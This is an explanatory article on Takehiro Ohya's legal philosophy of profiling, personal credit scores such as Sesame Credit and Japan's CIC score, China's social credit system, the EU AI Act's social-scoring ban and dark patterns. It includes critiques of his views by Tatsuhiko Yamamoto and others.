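# Takehiro Ohya on profiling, personal data and algorithmic decisions

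## Who Ohya is and the ideas he starts from

Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕, also romanised Oya) is a Japanese legal philosopher who studies how information technology affects law and government. Much of his work concerns companies and states that score people from data, steer their choices or hold information about them. According to his Keio University staff page, *Ohya, Takehiro*, he received his law degree from the University of Tokyo in 1997, spent four years there as a research fellow, taught at Nagoya University from 2001 and moved to Keio in Tokyo in October 2015. He has also sat on government panels, which he lists in *消費者法の位置付けと変容* (2024), his slides on the changing place of consumer law. They include a conference on networked AI at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Cabinet Office council on principles for a "human-centred" AI society, and two panels on consumer law,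 one about litigation on behalf of consumers and the other about misleading advertising. His current research project, which runs from April 2024 to March 2028, is about how AI affects the legal idea of the person. Its Japanese title, listed in *大屋 雄裕*, his entry in the national research grant database KAKEN, refers to the individual "wavering".

His interest in that theme predates his interest in AI. The subtitle of his 2007 book on liberty already referred to the disappearance of the "individual". He approaches the theme as a philosopher and leaves the drafting of statutes to others. He told a Tokyo audience in 2018 that bringing him a real legal problem is like asking a medical school's cancer-cell researcher to treat your child's cold.

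### Profiling

His work centres on profiling. EU legislators defined it in Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a natural person, in particular to analyse or predict that person's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (2017), in *プロファイリングの法的諸論点（試論）*, a paper on profiling and the Japanese constitution, notes that under the European guidelines on the regulation, merely sorting people by age or sex can count as profiling, even if nobody means to predict anything.

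Profiling has three steps. A motor insurer that prices its policies by how customers drive, for example, collects records of acceleration and braking, infers from them how likely each driver is to have an accident, and raises or lowers the premium accordingly. Yamamoto likewise divides the possible rules into those on acquiring data, on carrying out the profiling and on using the result, and asks how lawmakers should balance them. The distinction matters because a strict rule at one step can leave the next unregulated. A firm that may not collect health data without consent may still be able to infer pregnancy or depression from data that look harmless. The last step can also involve a human to different degrees. A bank clerk may read a machine-made profile and then decide on a loan, or an algorithm may decide alone. The special right in Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions in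 which no human plays a meaningful part.

Ohya's own account of profiling emphasizes inference. In *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治*, a 2021 paper on the Japanese government's plan for a data-driven "Society 5.0", he describes profiling as aimed at people's attributes rather than at the individuals who have them. The profiler looks for correlations between acts and states and uses them to predict what someone will want or do. He gives the example of air conditioners. Older ones required somebody to set a temperature, while newer ones set it automatically from the body heat and movements of the people in the room. Someone could set an older machine as if they were hot when they were not, but they cannot stop their skin from showing goosebumps. The person in the room is still necessary, but as an object to observe, and their deliberate actions only interfere with the measurement.

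Ohya does not deny the benefits. Infants and sick people cannot work a remote control, and old people get heatstroke because they do not notice the heat. Human reporting was never very reliable either. Convenience-store clerks used to key in each customer's apparent age group at the till, and Ohya says they had been entering him as a man in his forties for about twenty years. He worries that a system built on attributes may fail to account for a person who judges independently and sometimes declines to do what is best for society, or even for himself. He takes seriously the question of why such a person should matter, and begins with the answer that modern law has relied on.

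### Freedom, happiness and the strong individual

In *自律・代理・信頼*, a talk on autonomy, agency and trust, Ohya (2018) sets out an argument linking freedom to happiness. Its premises are that different things make different people happy, and that each person knows best what their own happiness consists in and how to achieve it. Others should therefore leave the choice to that person, as long as it does not obstruct anyone else's. If all this holds, the society that gives people the most freedom also gives them the most happiness, which Ohya calls the "marriage" of freedom and happiness.

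He connects it with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says the state may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Mill feared the tyranny of the majority. If a vote can justify any compulsion, the majority can impose its morals on everyone else. Ohya's example is heterosexuals imposing theirs on sexual minorities. Freedom of contract comes from the same idea. If each person is the best judge of their own good, officials have little reason to change terms that two people have agreed on.

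In the argument as Ohya states it, freedom is valuable because of its results. This makes the argument persuasive to people who care mostly about welfare, but also vulnerable to evidence that people choose poorly. Anyone who defends freedom because it produces happiness has to keep checking that it does, while such evidence would not undermine the view that people have a right to run their own lives, well or badly.

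Whether it does depends on the people. In his 2024 slides, Ohya calls the model person of modern law the "strong individual", someone who has enough intelligence and physical strength, understands their own desires, and actually makes decisions and acts on them. Legislators have always known that some people fall short of this. They have provided support and supervision for minors and for adults who cannot manage their affairs, and have presumed that everyone else is strong.

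The law relies on this presumption to guide conduct. Ohya explains that the threat of punishment or damages after an accident prevents accidents only because people foresee it and take care. To be guided in this way, a person must be able to predict the consequences of an act and to avoid the act. The law can still punish someone who lacks either ability, but it can't guide what they do.

The makers of modern law pictured the strong individual as a mature man of property, with enough judgement to decide and enough money to pay for his mistakes. Women and children were under his protection and control. Ohya welcomes the end of that subordination. He also concludes from the old arrangement that the "individual" who signed contracts and bore liability was in effect a household represented by the husband, so there was a gap between the legal person and the living human being from the start. This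 weakens the nostalgic story that self-sufficient individuals flourished until computers arrived.

What has changed, in his view, is the load. Social institutions have grown more complicated and faster, the amount of information in circulation has exploded, and human powers of understanding have stayed roughly where they were. People have therefore become weaker relative to their surroundings without becoming any stupider. Keio University's *Jurisprudence*, a 2019 profile based on an interview with him, reports the same view: information now moves at a speed and in a volume far beyond what one person can process, so that people cannot fully exercise their autonomy. (He has separate doubts about willpower, which bear on whether others may nudge people towards better choices.)

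For example, suppose a news app infers from Ohya's reading history that he is interested in Keio University, and puts Keio stories at the top of a small screen. He has limited time, so he reads from the top and misses news of Waseda, Keio's old rival. His clicks then confirm the app's original guess. It becomes hard to tell whether he is reading what he wants to read or what somebody else wants him to read, even though nobody has deceived him or forbidden him anything.

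Overload weakens only part of the argument linking freedom and happiness. It leaves intact the first step, that happiness differs between people, but casts doubt on the claim that each person is the best judge of their own. Even there, it mainly affects knowledge of means and consequences. Someone who cannot possibly read the terms of forty online services may still know perfectly well that she wants to be a nurse. Overload affects people's goals more slowly, through cases like the news app, where the selection of news gradually shapes the reader's taste. It also doesn't follow that a company or a ministry would judge better. Ohya offers the point as a diagnosis and cites no measurements for it, but readers who have accepted terms without reading them will probably agree with much of it.

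### The power of design

The designers of a news app influence what people do without giving them orders. Ohya describes this kind of power using the ideas of Lawrence Lessig, the American constitutional scholar who wrote *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Lessig identified four ways to get people to do something or refrain from it: law, social norms, the market, and what he called architecture, the built environment of social life.

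Ohya illustrates all four with one problem. Suppose a city wants homeless people to stop sleeping in an underpass. Legislators can ban it and penalise those who disobey. Neighbours can try persuasion and, if that fails, shun those who stay. Officials can open free shelters or subsidise cheap lodgings, since presumably nobody prefers to sleep on concrete. Or they can alter the underpass so that nobody can lie down in it. The Tokyo government did this in the passage from Shinjuku Station towards its own offices, filling the recesses along the wall with what it called artistic objects. Airport seating is a milder example. Ohya inspected every sofa in the international departure lobby at Nagoya's airport and found that none had three seats in a row without an armrest between them. He has slept on sofas at Incheon, near Seoul, that do.

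Design can limit conduct, as law does, but it doesn't depend on people knowing about the limit. Someone who reads a ban on lying down can weigh the fine and lie down anyway, whereas an armrest stops even a traveller who has never thought about it. Design also leaves no room for mercy. Ohya recalls the Greek myth in which the king of Troy orders a servant to kill the infant Paris, and the servant, unable to do it, abandons the child on a mountain instead. People sometimes admire such disobedience, but it is possible only when a human has to carry out the order, and a machine that carries out orders automatically removes that possibility.

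This is a political matter because of who does the designing. Constitutional lawyers have traditionally treated the state as the greatest danger to individual freedom. But whoever owns a space has the right to arrange it, and private bodies own a great deal. Keio University's profile uses the term "intermediary organisations" for bodies between the state and the individual, which were churches in earlier centuries and are now often multinational companies.

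These companies face weaker checks than politicians do. A member of parliament also acts on guesses about what people will come to want, and may guess wrong or mix in his own interests, but voters can judge the results and remove him. Ohya observes that large technology companies answer to their shareholders, and that the users whose lives they shape have no comparable vote. Users can switch to a competitor if there is one, but he notes that a few firms dominate these markets.

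### Three possible societies

In a 2014 book whose title translates as *Give Me Liberty, or Give Me Happiness*, Ohya asked what sort of society could still keep individuals free if the state and private companies both hold power over them, and if individuals are weaker than the law supposes. He considered three possible societies.

The first is a new medievalism, a phrase that usually refers to a world in which authority is split among many overlapping bodies, so that a person's freedom depends on which of them he belongs to or is dealing with. The second is "government house utilitarianism", a label that the British philosopher Bernard Williams took from the residences of colonial governors. A small elite works out what will make everyone happiest and arranges matters accordingly, while the population need not know or understand the principle. Ohya calls the third the hyper-panopticon, after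 Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell and the prisoners, who never know when he is looking, learn to behave as if he always were. In Ohya's version, everybody watches everybody else without a central tower, and the state is watched just as its citizens are.

According to Keio University, Ohya argues that if people must give up the basic principles of modern society and choose among these three, only the hyper-panopticon is acceptable, "however unpleasant", because only it satisfies the concept of justice, which he equates with universal equality. The hyper-panopticon applies one rule to everyone. The other two seem to fail his standard because a medieval order gives people different rights according to their attachments, and a utilitarian elite exempts itself from the treatment it gives others. Ohya still held to this idea in 2018,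 when he objected that government by a watcher whom nobody watches lacks "reversibility", meaning roughly that the watcher and the watched could never change places.

Other writers have imagined similar worlds. Akeo Tabata (2026), in *21世紀の監視社会論*, a survey of writing on surveillance, mentions the novelist David Brin's *The Transparent Society*, which describes a world where the powerful and the powerless are equally visible. Tabata also mentions Jeffrey Rosen's word "omnipticon", which means everyone watching everyone. But does equal visibility give people equal power?

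Ohya's own work gives several good reasons to doubt it. He points out that Bentham thought the public needed to do more than see its rulers. Bentham also wanted a "public opinion tribunal" and some means of replacing rulers who misbehaved. A citizen who sees an official take a bribe, but can neither vote nor sue, gains only information. Visibility can also help rulers. Millions of people can see a head of government on television every evening, and this usually benefits the head of government.

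The overload argument raises another problem. If people cannot keep up with the information they already receive, they are unlikely to keep up with a complete record of their government and of one another, but organisations with analysts and computers will. Equal access to the footage would then favour whoever can search it, most likely the same states and companies that the arrangement was supposed to restrain.

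Exposure also harms some people more than others. When everyone's private life is visible, the majority's habits attract no attention, but a minority's may attract a great deal. This is the tyranny that Mill feared, and it can now happen without a law. Some people can also escape the consequences of being visible, and Tabata cites the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's view that the ability to escape has itself become an instrument of power. A company that can move its business abroad and a tenant who cannot move house may be equally visible but face very different consequences.

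None of this makes the other two societies any better, and Ohya claims only that the hyper-panopticon is the least bad of the three. It at least exposes rulers to the same surveillance as everyone else, and people can hardly hold officials to account for conduct they cannot see. But for that surveillance to restrain anyone, citizens would also need elections, courts and some protection for unpopular minorities. A society that still had all of these would have kept many of the modern principles that Ohya supposes it was forced to give up.

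## Credit scores used by companies: fair treatment and discrimination

Ohya is far less worried about companies rating their customers than his account of overloaded individuals might suggest. A personal credit score is a number that sums up how far others can trust someone to pay debts and keep agreements. In *個人信用スコアの社会的意義* ("The social significance of personal credit scores", 2019), Ohya argues that such scores can make companies treat people more fairly, then asks where that argument no longer holds. The paper covers practical questions, and he leaves the theoretical ones to a companion chapter, "Profiling, reasons, personality" (プロファイリング・理由・人格). According to Kyushu University's notice, the chapter appeared in February 2020 in a book on AI and society that he co-edited.

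### Sesame Credit

Ohya's main example is Sesame Credit, or Zhima Credit, which the Chinese company Alibaba launched in 2015 alongside its payment service Alipay. As he describes it in February 2019, the app shows each user a score between 350 and 950 points and a chart of five fields: personal attributes such as education and income, record of keeping agreements, spending habits, social connections and credit history. Users can see how they do in each field, but not how many points a university degree or a late payment is worth.

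The app also gives tips for raising the score, such as paying water and electricity bills on time, using electronic money so that spending is recorded, and helping other people. Car owners can earn extra points by submitting a photo of their proof of ownership. Alibaba thus rewards people for giving it more information about themselves as well as for behaving well.

A good score mostly saves its holder from paying deposits. Hotels in the Alibaba group and landlords on a rental site waive them, and public libraries lend books without one. Lenders also decide faster or charge less interest, hospitals treat patients first and bill them afterwards, and some travellers can get a foreign visa without proving their bank balance.

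These details date from 2019. *信用スコアを磨く* (2025), an article on credit scores and personal finances by Kobara, a researcher at the NLI Research Institute in Tokyo, still describes Sesame Credit as widely used. But its details of the service come from a 2018 Japanese government white paper, so they do not show whether the points and perks have changed since.

### From distrust to fair treatment

Ohya begins by arguing that modern Europeans could trust strangers partly because the state had already identified and excluded untrustworthy people. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, every inn refuses Jean Valjean because the authorities have sent word that he has just left prison. French village officials once issued passports for travel inside France, mainly to keep undesirable people out of Paris. In China, by contrast, the state had little contact with most people's economic lives, and they relied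 on relatives and neighbours for credit and had to assume that strangers were untrustworthy.

That assumption harms honest people. A library that can't tell careful borrowers from thieves demands a deposit from both, which inconveniences the careful borrowers needlessly. A hospital that wants payment in advance turns away sick people who would have paid later. General distrust can even make people less honest, because those who will be treated as cheats whatever they do have little reason not to cheat when they would gain more than the deposit they would lose.

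Ohya then applies the old principle of justice that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently. Requiring a deposit from everyone treats reliable and unreliable people the same, even though the deposit is about reliability. He therefore calls the old arrangement discriminatory, despite its apparent equality, and regards a score that exempts reliable people from the deposit as reducing discrimination. He thinks this helps explain why some Chinese users speak approvingly of a "digital god" watching them.

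He also sees little new in the practice. People who apply for a credit card, a phone on instalments or life insurance already let a company judge them, and pay more if the company thinks they are risky. Some people will dislike having a permanent score, while others will enjoy improving it as if it were a phone game, and Ohya does not think one person's displeasure is enough to condemn an institution. He also does not think that rewards for good behaviour violate Mill's harm principle, since nobody forces users to earn them.

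The formula does not specify what makes two cases alike. Ohya chooses reliability, which is the natural choice for a library deposit. But Sesame Credit also uses education, income and friends, so two people who have always paid their bills may get different scores because one of them knows richer people. Ohya describes scoring as a way for people to show, through their own lives and records, that they can be trusted. This description fits Sesame Credit's fields for agreements and credit history much better than its field for social connections.

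### Low scores without fault, and groundless criteria

Some people will score badly through no fault of their own. Ohya gives the example of people born with disabilities that prevent them from earning, but says this is not the problem at issue. He argues that a company may treat customers according to their credit, and that helping people at a structural disadvantage is a task for society, or for the government responsible for society as a whole.

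There is a good case for dividing the work this way. A bank that lent to people who could not repay would have to recover its losses from other borrowers, and a rival that refused them could undercut it. The government can spread the cost over all taxpayers, and a pension helps someone with no income more than a debt does. But money cannot replace everything a person may lose because of a low score. If landlords use the score, a disabled person with an adequate pension may still fail to find a flat. Japanese legislators have already given businesses part of the task by requiring them, since April 2024, to make reasonable accommodation for disabled people unless the burden is excessive. Ohya's answer also depends on the government actually helping, and companies can go on scoring people even if it doesn't.

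Ohya relies on competition to deal with criteria unrelated to risk or ability. An employer who judges staff by blood type or star sign will waste good workers and become less competitive than employers who choose better. He thinks the market might also correct mistakes in Sesame Credit, because that score competed with one from Tencent, the company behind WeChat.

This works only if somebody notices the mistake. An employer who rejects everyone with type B blood never sees how well they would have worked, and a lender who refuses them never learns that they would have repaid. If every firm shares the superstition, or buys its scores from the same supplier, none of them falls behind. A firm that gives blood type only a slight weight among hundreds of factors may lose so little that it never finds out, although that weight can still decide a borderline application. The politician Fumiaki Kobayashi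 suggests a partial remedy in Keio University's round-table discussion *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking* (2019). He says a single AI system will certainly be biased, but several with different biases work like a panel of interviewers. However, systems trained on the same records may well share the same biases.

### Rational discrimination

Ohya accepts that competition does not prevent discrimination when it is profitable. He uses "rational discrimination" to mean unequal treatment that profits the decision-maker because membership of a group correlates with risk. His example is mortgage lending in the United States, where black Americans have, on average, less education and lower incomes than white Americans because of a long history of mistreatment. A bank that counted race as a sign of risk could therefore save money by refusing black applicants. It is wrong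 to hold these applicants responsible for a risk that injustice created, but the risk is real, and other banks have the same reason to refuse them.

Banning banks from using race may not prevent discrimination, because they can use a proxy variable instead. A proxy variable is permitted data that stands in for a prohibited characteristic. In the United States, postcodes can stand in for race because black and white Americans often live in different areas.

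In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. Wherever they live, 4% of group A and 8% of group B default. Lenders refuse any category of applicants with a default rate above 6%. They are not allowed to ask which group an applicant belongs to, but they may use postcodes.

| | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
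| Postcode X | 200 | 800 | 8 + 64 = 72 | 7.2% |
| Postcode Y | 800 | 200 | 32 + 16 = 48 | 4.8% |

Lenders refuse applicants from postcode X and accept those from postcode Y. This shuts out 80% of group B and 20% of group A, even though no lender knows who belongs to which group. A rival that lent to everyone in X on the same terms would lose money, so competition does not end the exclusion. Yet 928 of the 1,000 people in X would have repaid, including 736 from group B.

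These refusals also fail Ohya's test of justice, because lenders treat careful borrowers in X and Y differently even though they are like cases. With individual payment records, lenders could identify many of the 928. Ohya can therefore favour detailed scoring and worry about discrimination without contradiction, because better information about a person's conduct reduces the need for crude categories. However, more data can also contain better proxies, and a score could become more accurate because of either the proxies or the information about conduct.

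If the law bans postcodes too, lenders face a single pool of 2,000 people with 120 expected defaults, or exactly 6%, and lend to everyone. Group A's borrowers in effect cover some of group B's losses. If 9% of group B defaulted instead of 8%, the pool's rate would be 6.5% and lenders would refuse everyone. A ban on suspect data can therefore restore access to credit, but somebody has to bear the cost, and sometimes everyone loses access.

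Ohya leaves the disabled applicant's case to the government's social policy but wants rules for companies in the black applicant's case, although neither person is to blame for the risk. Perhaps this is because the bank judges the disabled applicant on his own income and the black applicant on the average of a group, though Ohya does not say so. The reason he gives is that past injustice created the black applicant's risk, but that would also apply to disabled people whom schools and employers have shut out.

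### Competition, neutrality and audit

The market can correct bad scores only if people have somewhere else to go, so Ohya looks first to competition law. Regulators should prevent monopolies and oligopolies in scoring, so that several independent assessments exist and people can move between them. He also assumes that people can leave scoring services altogether. (Nobody can leave the state in this way, which is central to his objection to state social credit.)

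At least one Japanese scoring service has closed for lack of user support. Kobara gives the example of Yahoo! Score, which withdrew after about a year. Koguchi's survey in *The potential for credit scores as a service* (2020) found that people valued opt-in consent and the erasure of their scores once they stopped using a service. Without erasure, leaving a service would do little for customers, because their old scores could still circulate.

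To counter rational discrimination, Ohya wants the government to restrict the use of suspect grounds such as race, and he wants companies to prove that they do not discriminate. Companies need not reveal everything about their data and how they use it. He suggests that they prove neutrality on the attributes under suspicion, publish some information about how they use data, and undergo audits by third parties. Where necessary, an auditor could work rather like an ombudsman and inspect a company's secrets without publishing them.

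His Keio colleague Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer, is much more critical of scoring but accepts some of the reasons for secrecy. In *信用スコアの課題と今後* (2019), an article on the problems of credit scores, he notes that users who knew the full formula would adjust their behaviour to it and make its predictions worse. Companies also keep changing their algorithms, and the law may protect them as intellectual property. Even a willing company may struggle to explain a complex model. At the Keio University round table, the computer scientist Hiromi Arai said that an explanation has to leave things out for people to understand it, and may then differ from what the system does.

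Ohya does not define "neutrality". The lender in the invented example could truthfully prove that it never looked at anyone's group and applied the same 6% limit to both postcodes, but an auditor who compared refusals would find 80% against 20%. According to Yamamoto, American credit law bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, religion or sex, and in principle from using practices that look neutral but hurt minorities disproportionately. Since Ohya raises the problem of postcodes, his auditors would have to examine results as well as data. To do so, they would need to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to, which lenders may not take into account. This is a good reason to give the task to an outsider who can keep that information confidential.

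Such an audit may not help someone whose own file is wrong. Yamamoto points out that other people may use a person's account. If a nephew borrows his aunt's login and misses payments, her score may fall, and she cannot find out why unless the company lets her check the data.

### Yamamoto and the downward spiral

Yamamoto grants that scoring can bring loans to young people and minorities who have no conventional credit history. He worries mainly about people with low scores once many institutions use the scores. In his 2017 paper on profiling, he imagines a student who applies for a job at a telecommunications company and is rejected by its AI system. Other companies with the same system reject him too. The student wonders whether the cause was an activist friend on social media or a photograph he "liked" years earlier, but the company calls its method a trade secret. He takes badly paid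 jobs. At thirty he asks a bank for a loan to start a business, and another algorithm turns him down, perhaps because of those jobs.

Yamamoto adapted the story from the American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, and calls the people caught in such a spiral a "virtual slum". The student avoids others in his position because he has heard that contact with them would lower his score further.

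The story is fictional, but it shows a gap in Ohya's argument. Ohya asks whether a company is right to treat a customer according to risk, and each company in the story might answer that it is. But one refusal helps to produce the data behind the next. Someone who cannot get a good job because of a low score earns less, and then becomes the bad risk that the score predicted.

The danger grows as more kinds of companies use the same score. Ayumi Yamori of the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu explains in *人事のAI原則* (2019), an issue of the magazine *Works* on AI in personnel management, that lenders, landlords and employers have mostly used separate criteria. Someone who fails to get a loan can still find a job, and may then qualify for the loan. A shared score could remove that second chance. Her team estimated that between 340 and 540 million people in the G20 countries could fall into virtual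 slums if AI scoring became widespread. The figure, which the magazine presents as hypothetical, is better evidence of what her team feared than of how many people scores have actually excluded.

Yamamoto bases his objection on respect for the individual, which Article 13 of the Japanese constitution protects. In the same magazine, he explains that this includes freedom from group ties and the freedom to design one's own life. Under the old status system, by contrast, a farmer's child had to farm. Scoring places people in segments, and even in a narrow segment where many people default, that probability may not fit an individual applicant. He also cites a 2013 Supreme Court decision on inheritance, which held that the law may not disadvantage children for matters they could neither choose nor change. Yamamoto asks whether profilers should likewise exclude some facts altogether.

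Ohya could reply that lenders without scores also generalise, and do it more crudely. Yamamoto agrees that human recruiters have prejudices about universities or women, but thinks rejected applicants could at least guess why they were turned down. He doesn't oppose prediction as such. At the Keio University round table, he welcomed the idea of a system that would track an older driver's actual abilities and compensate for weaknesses, instead of taking the licence away because of a diagnosis. He and Ohya differ more over what individuals should be able to find out and challenge.

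Ohya and Yamamoto also differ over Sesame Credit's hints. Ohya counts these as a form of accountability because they show users how to improve. Yamamoto worries that people who don't know what affects their scores will avoid harmless activities and conform to whatever the company recommends. A hint to pay bills on time does not explain why a score fell last month. Yamamoto prefers an example from the European guidelines on profiling, in which a motor insurer shows customers which driving habits raise their premiums and how to change those habits. The insurer tells drivers what they need to know without publishing its algorithm, so Ohya could accept this approach too.

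More accurate scores would reduce some unfairness but leave people with less privacy. Yamamoto observed at the Keio University round table that judging people's efforts accurately means recording their behaviour almost continuously. If people may withhold what they like, the predictions get worse, and those who are good at presenting themselves gain an advantage. Kobayashi answered that each person should decide what to disclose. But people can come under pressure to disclose even when nobody requires it. Once most reliable borrowers disclose their records to get better terms, lenders will start to treat withholding them as a bad sign, and reliable borrowers who want privacy will get worse terms. This weakens Ohya's assumption that people can stay out of scoring.

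### SCHUFA and Japan's CIC score

The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened the position of individual applicants. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Article 22 covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so it had seemed to leave out agencies that merely supply a score to a bank. Under the ruling, such an agency needs an exception under Article 22, with safeguards for the applicant such as human review and a chance to contest the result. Ohya's audits would check the scoring system but would not give applicants these rights.

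In Japan, the credit agency CIC introduced a score of 200 to 800 points in November 2024. According to Kobara, CIC leaves out age, sex, employer and address. It uses payment history, outstanding debt, the number and length of credit contracts, and recent applications, and provides up to four reasons for each score. Lenders use the score only for credit decisions, which limits the spread that Yamori fears. It comes closer than Sesame Credit to Ohya's idea of letting people use their own records to show that they can be trusted. The length of a contract can still act as a proxy for age, because a 22-year-old cannot have held a credit card for twenty years.

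## Social credit and manipulative design: who decides what people should want

Ohya tolerates credit scores, but not when the state runs them. In the second half of his 2019 paper, he considers what happens when a government adopts the technique and applies it to everyone. He has in mind China's social credit system. Such systems are run by the state or integrated with it, and they rate people or firms and attach rewards or penalties across many areas of life. He objects to this as paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. The exact nature of his objection matters because five years later he was advising a Japanese government panel on how to protect consumers from their own bad choices.

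### Digital Leninism

Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist at the University of Trier and founder of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, coined the term "digital Leninism" for Chinese party rule supported by big data. As Ohya summarises Heilmann's 2016 article, Xi Jinping saw widespread corruption as a sign that the Communist Party was losing control. He purged officials, tightened party discipline and gave policy decisions to small groups that he often led himself.

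Heilmann thought Xi had turned digital technology to the party's advantage, even though online communication between equals seemed a poor fit for the party's style of rule. Besides censoring content, the authorities steered ordinary citizens towards approved websites and adjusted propaganda so that users would rate it better. Heilmann expected them to use big data for policing next, with social credit at the core. He sketched three futures for China, none of which led to liberal democracy: gradual decentralisation, a repressive security state, and a collapse of central control like Russia's in the 1990s.

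Heilmann did not explain why he called this Leninism rather than Marxism or Maoism. Ohya offers a reason, though he notes that Heilmann may not share it. Marx expected workers to revolt because exploitation would make them poorer until they reached their limit. Lenin found that Russian workers were often not revolutionary. He concluded that they did not understand their own situation and so lacked the will they ought to have had. He thought a vanguard party that understood their situation better should form that will for them and carry it out. The party would be compelling the workers from outside while claiming to serve their best interests.

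Ohya thinks a state score does the same with phones and points. Officials decide in advance what citizens ought to want, then motivate each of them to act accordingly. This creates an absolute asymmetry between the people who decide and the people whose will is decided for them, whereas a modern state is supposed to treat all citizens equally as autonomous individuals. He adds that China is an "essential other" from a separate tradition, rather than a latecomer following the Western path, as Japan once was. This seems to conflict with his own explanation, since Lenin was adapting a German philosopher, and with the end of the paper, where Ohya warns that paternalism is gaining support in the West too.

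The comparison with Lenin fits some state measures better than others. Every government tells people what to do, and it can fine them for dumping rubbish without claiming to know what they really want. The comparison is strongest where officials reward conduct that Mill's harm principle would leave to the individual, such as volunteering or visiting one's parents. It also fits some companies. Sesame Credit's tips included helping other people, and Ohya applies his description to personal credit scoring in general. He therefore needs another argument to explain why Alibaba may score people this way if the Chinese government may not.

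### Why the state is different

That argument is about whether people can leave. A customer who dislikes one company's score can move to a competitor or do without. Ohya says that the state, within its own legal system and market, is a provider nobody can leave. It also has the force to impose its demands and claims to act legitimately, so he compares it to Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's image of an overwhelmingly powerful sovereign. Once a government combines private scores with its own identity records, a low score applies to its holder everywhere.

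Ohya concludes that a society founded on freedom and equality should not permit a state score covering everyone. He would allow other public uses of big data that don't officially rate people's trustworthiness, provided they are transparent and more tightly limited than private uses. He finds support in the October 2018 guidelines of the Public Voice, a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in the United States. The Public Voice calls for a ban on general-purpose scoring by governments, on the ground that competition or regulation can restrain a private scorer but nothing comparable restrains the state.

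An obvious reply is that citizens of a democracy can vote, even though they can't easily leave. Ohya himself has pointed out that users of large technology companies have no such vote, though they can leave if they are dissatisfied. Citizens in China have little ability to do either, so the case against a state score is strongest there. The case is weaker against an elected government, because voters could repeal the score. But a majority might keep a score that penalizes a minority's way of life, and members of that minority would be outvoted and unable to leave easily.

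### What China has built

Ohya's account of China was more careful than many at the time. He wrote in February 2019 that public scoring existed only in some localities and sectors, that no national database connected them, and that Alibaba and Tencent ran their scores as separate businesses. He thought the danger was real because the government planned to complete a social credit system by 2020 and the central bank decided which companies could act as credit agencies.

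China had no single national score for individuals by the end of 2020 and still does not have one. What officials call the social credit system is a collection of databases, blacklists and ratings kept by different authorities, and much of it concerns whether businesses pay their taxes or obey safety rules. In March 2025 the central offices of the party and the government issued 23 measures to improve the system. The measures aim at common rules and shared data covering companies, public bodies and individuals, which is a kind of integration, but they do not combine these records into one score per citizen. The central bank declined to license Sesame Credit and did not turn it into an official agency. In 2018 it licensed a new company, Baihang, in which Alibaba's affiliate and seven other firms hold minority stakes.

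Some parts of the system still restrict individuals severely. The Supreme People's Court keeps a list of people who have not complied with court judgments, usually about debts, and bars them from flights and high-speed trains. Ohya cites a separate policy, announced in March 2018, that banned people from trains or planes for up to a year for offences such as smoking on board or using expired tickets. Travel bans can have effects well beyond the original offence. But a court that makes a debtor pay is enforcing the creditor's rights, and it can do this without deciding what the debtor should want. Local schemes are much closer to what Ohya calls digital Leninism. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong, for example, gave residents points for good deeds and deducted them for bad ones. Ohya's argument is therefore a good objection to schemes of this kind, which China has tried in some places, but it does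 not describe the national system as a whole well.

### The European ban

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, which is close to Ohya's distinction. The final Act dropped that limit. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited both public and private bodies from using AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

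The European test therefore depends on how far a score is used beyond its original context and how much harm it does, whoever issues it. A bank can still judge loan applicants by their repayment records. A landlord who rejects tenants because an AI system gave them a low score based on who their friends are may be breaking the law, even if the tenants could rent elsewhere. Ohya would leave them to find another landlord, unless the score discriminated on a suspect ground such as race. The Act deals better with people who can technically go elsewhere but face the same score everywhere.

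But Ohya is stricter about governments. He would reject a universal state score even if every penalty were mild and relevant, because he objects to the position it gives the state. The Act would not necessarily prohibit such a score. It also applies only to AI systems, so a town hall that added up points with a simple fixed formula might fall outside it altogether.

### Dark patterns without a villain

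In February 2024 Ohya addressed an expert panel of Japan's Consumer Commission (消費者委員会), which the prime minister had asked to rethink consumer law. He illustrated the "marriage" of freedom and happiness with a trade between two men, one tired of fish and the other tired of meat. If they swap a kilogram of each, both are better off, although the amount of food has not changed. On this view, the state need only prevent force and threats, and consumer law is a set of exceptions for vulnerable groups and a few troublesome types of contract.

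Dark patterns, which are interfaces designed so that users act against their own interest without noticing, do not fit this scheme. Ohya showed the panel an online shop that offered either ten large apples for 3,980 yen or ten kilograms of apples for more. The ten apples look cheaper, but ten kilograms is several dozen apples, and hardly anyone knows what a large apple weighs. Shoppers with good judgement are misled too. He calls this situational vulnerability, because it comes from the circumstances in which people choose and can affect anybody.

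A web page can end up misleading shoppers even if its designers only wanted to sell more apples. In A/B testing, a company shows visitors one of two versions of a page at random and keeps the one that sells more. It then tests two variants of the winner, and so on. Suppose one version wins because its photographs are clearer, and the next wins because shoppers overlook a box that signs them up for monthly deliveries. The company can't tell these apart from the sales figures alone. After enough rounds, the page may be thoroughly misleading.

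This is a problem for laws that require malice. But a company can also measure refunds, complaints and how many customers cancel as soon as they notice a charge, not only sales. Ohya did not propose a duty to check these, though it would follow naturally from his account, since it would cover a careless firm without requiring proof that it meant harm.

Consumers may also lose time. Ohya described video services that recommend one clip after another and play the next automatically, so that viewers keep watching and see more advertisements. The services pay creators according to views, which encourages ever more striking videos. Viewers pay nothing but give up time they could have used to earn money. His other example, that Google reads users' emails to target advertising, was out of date because Google had announced in 2017 that it would stop doing so.

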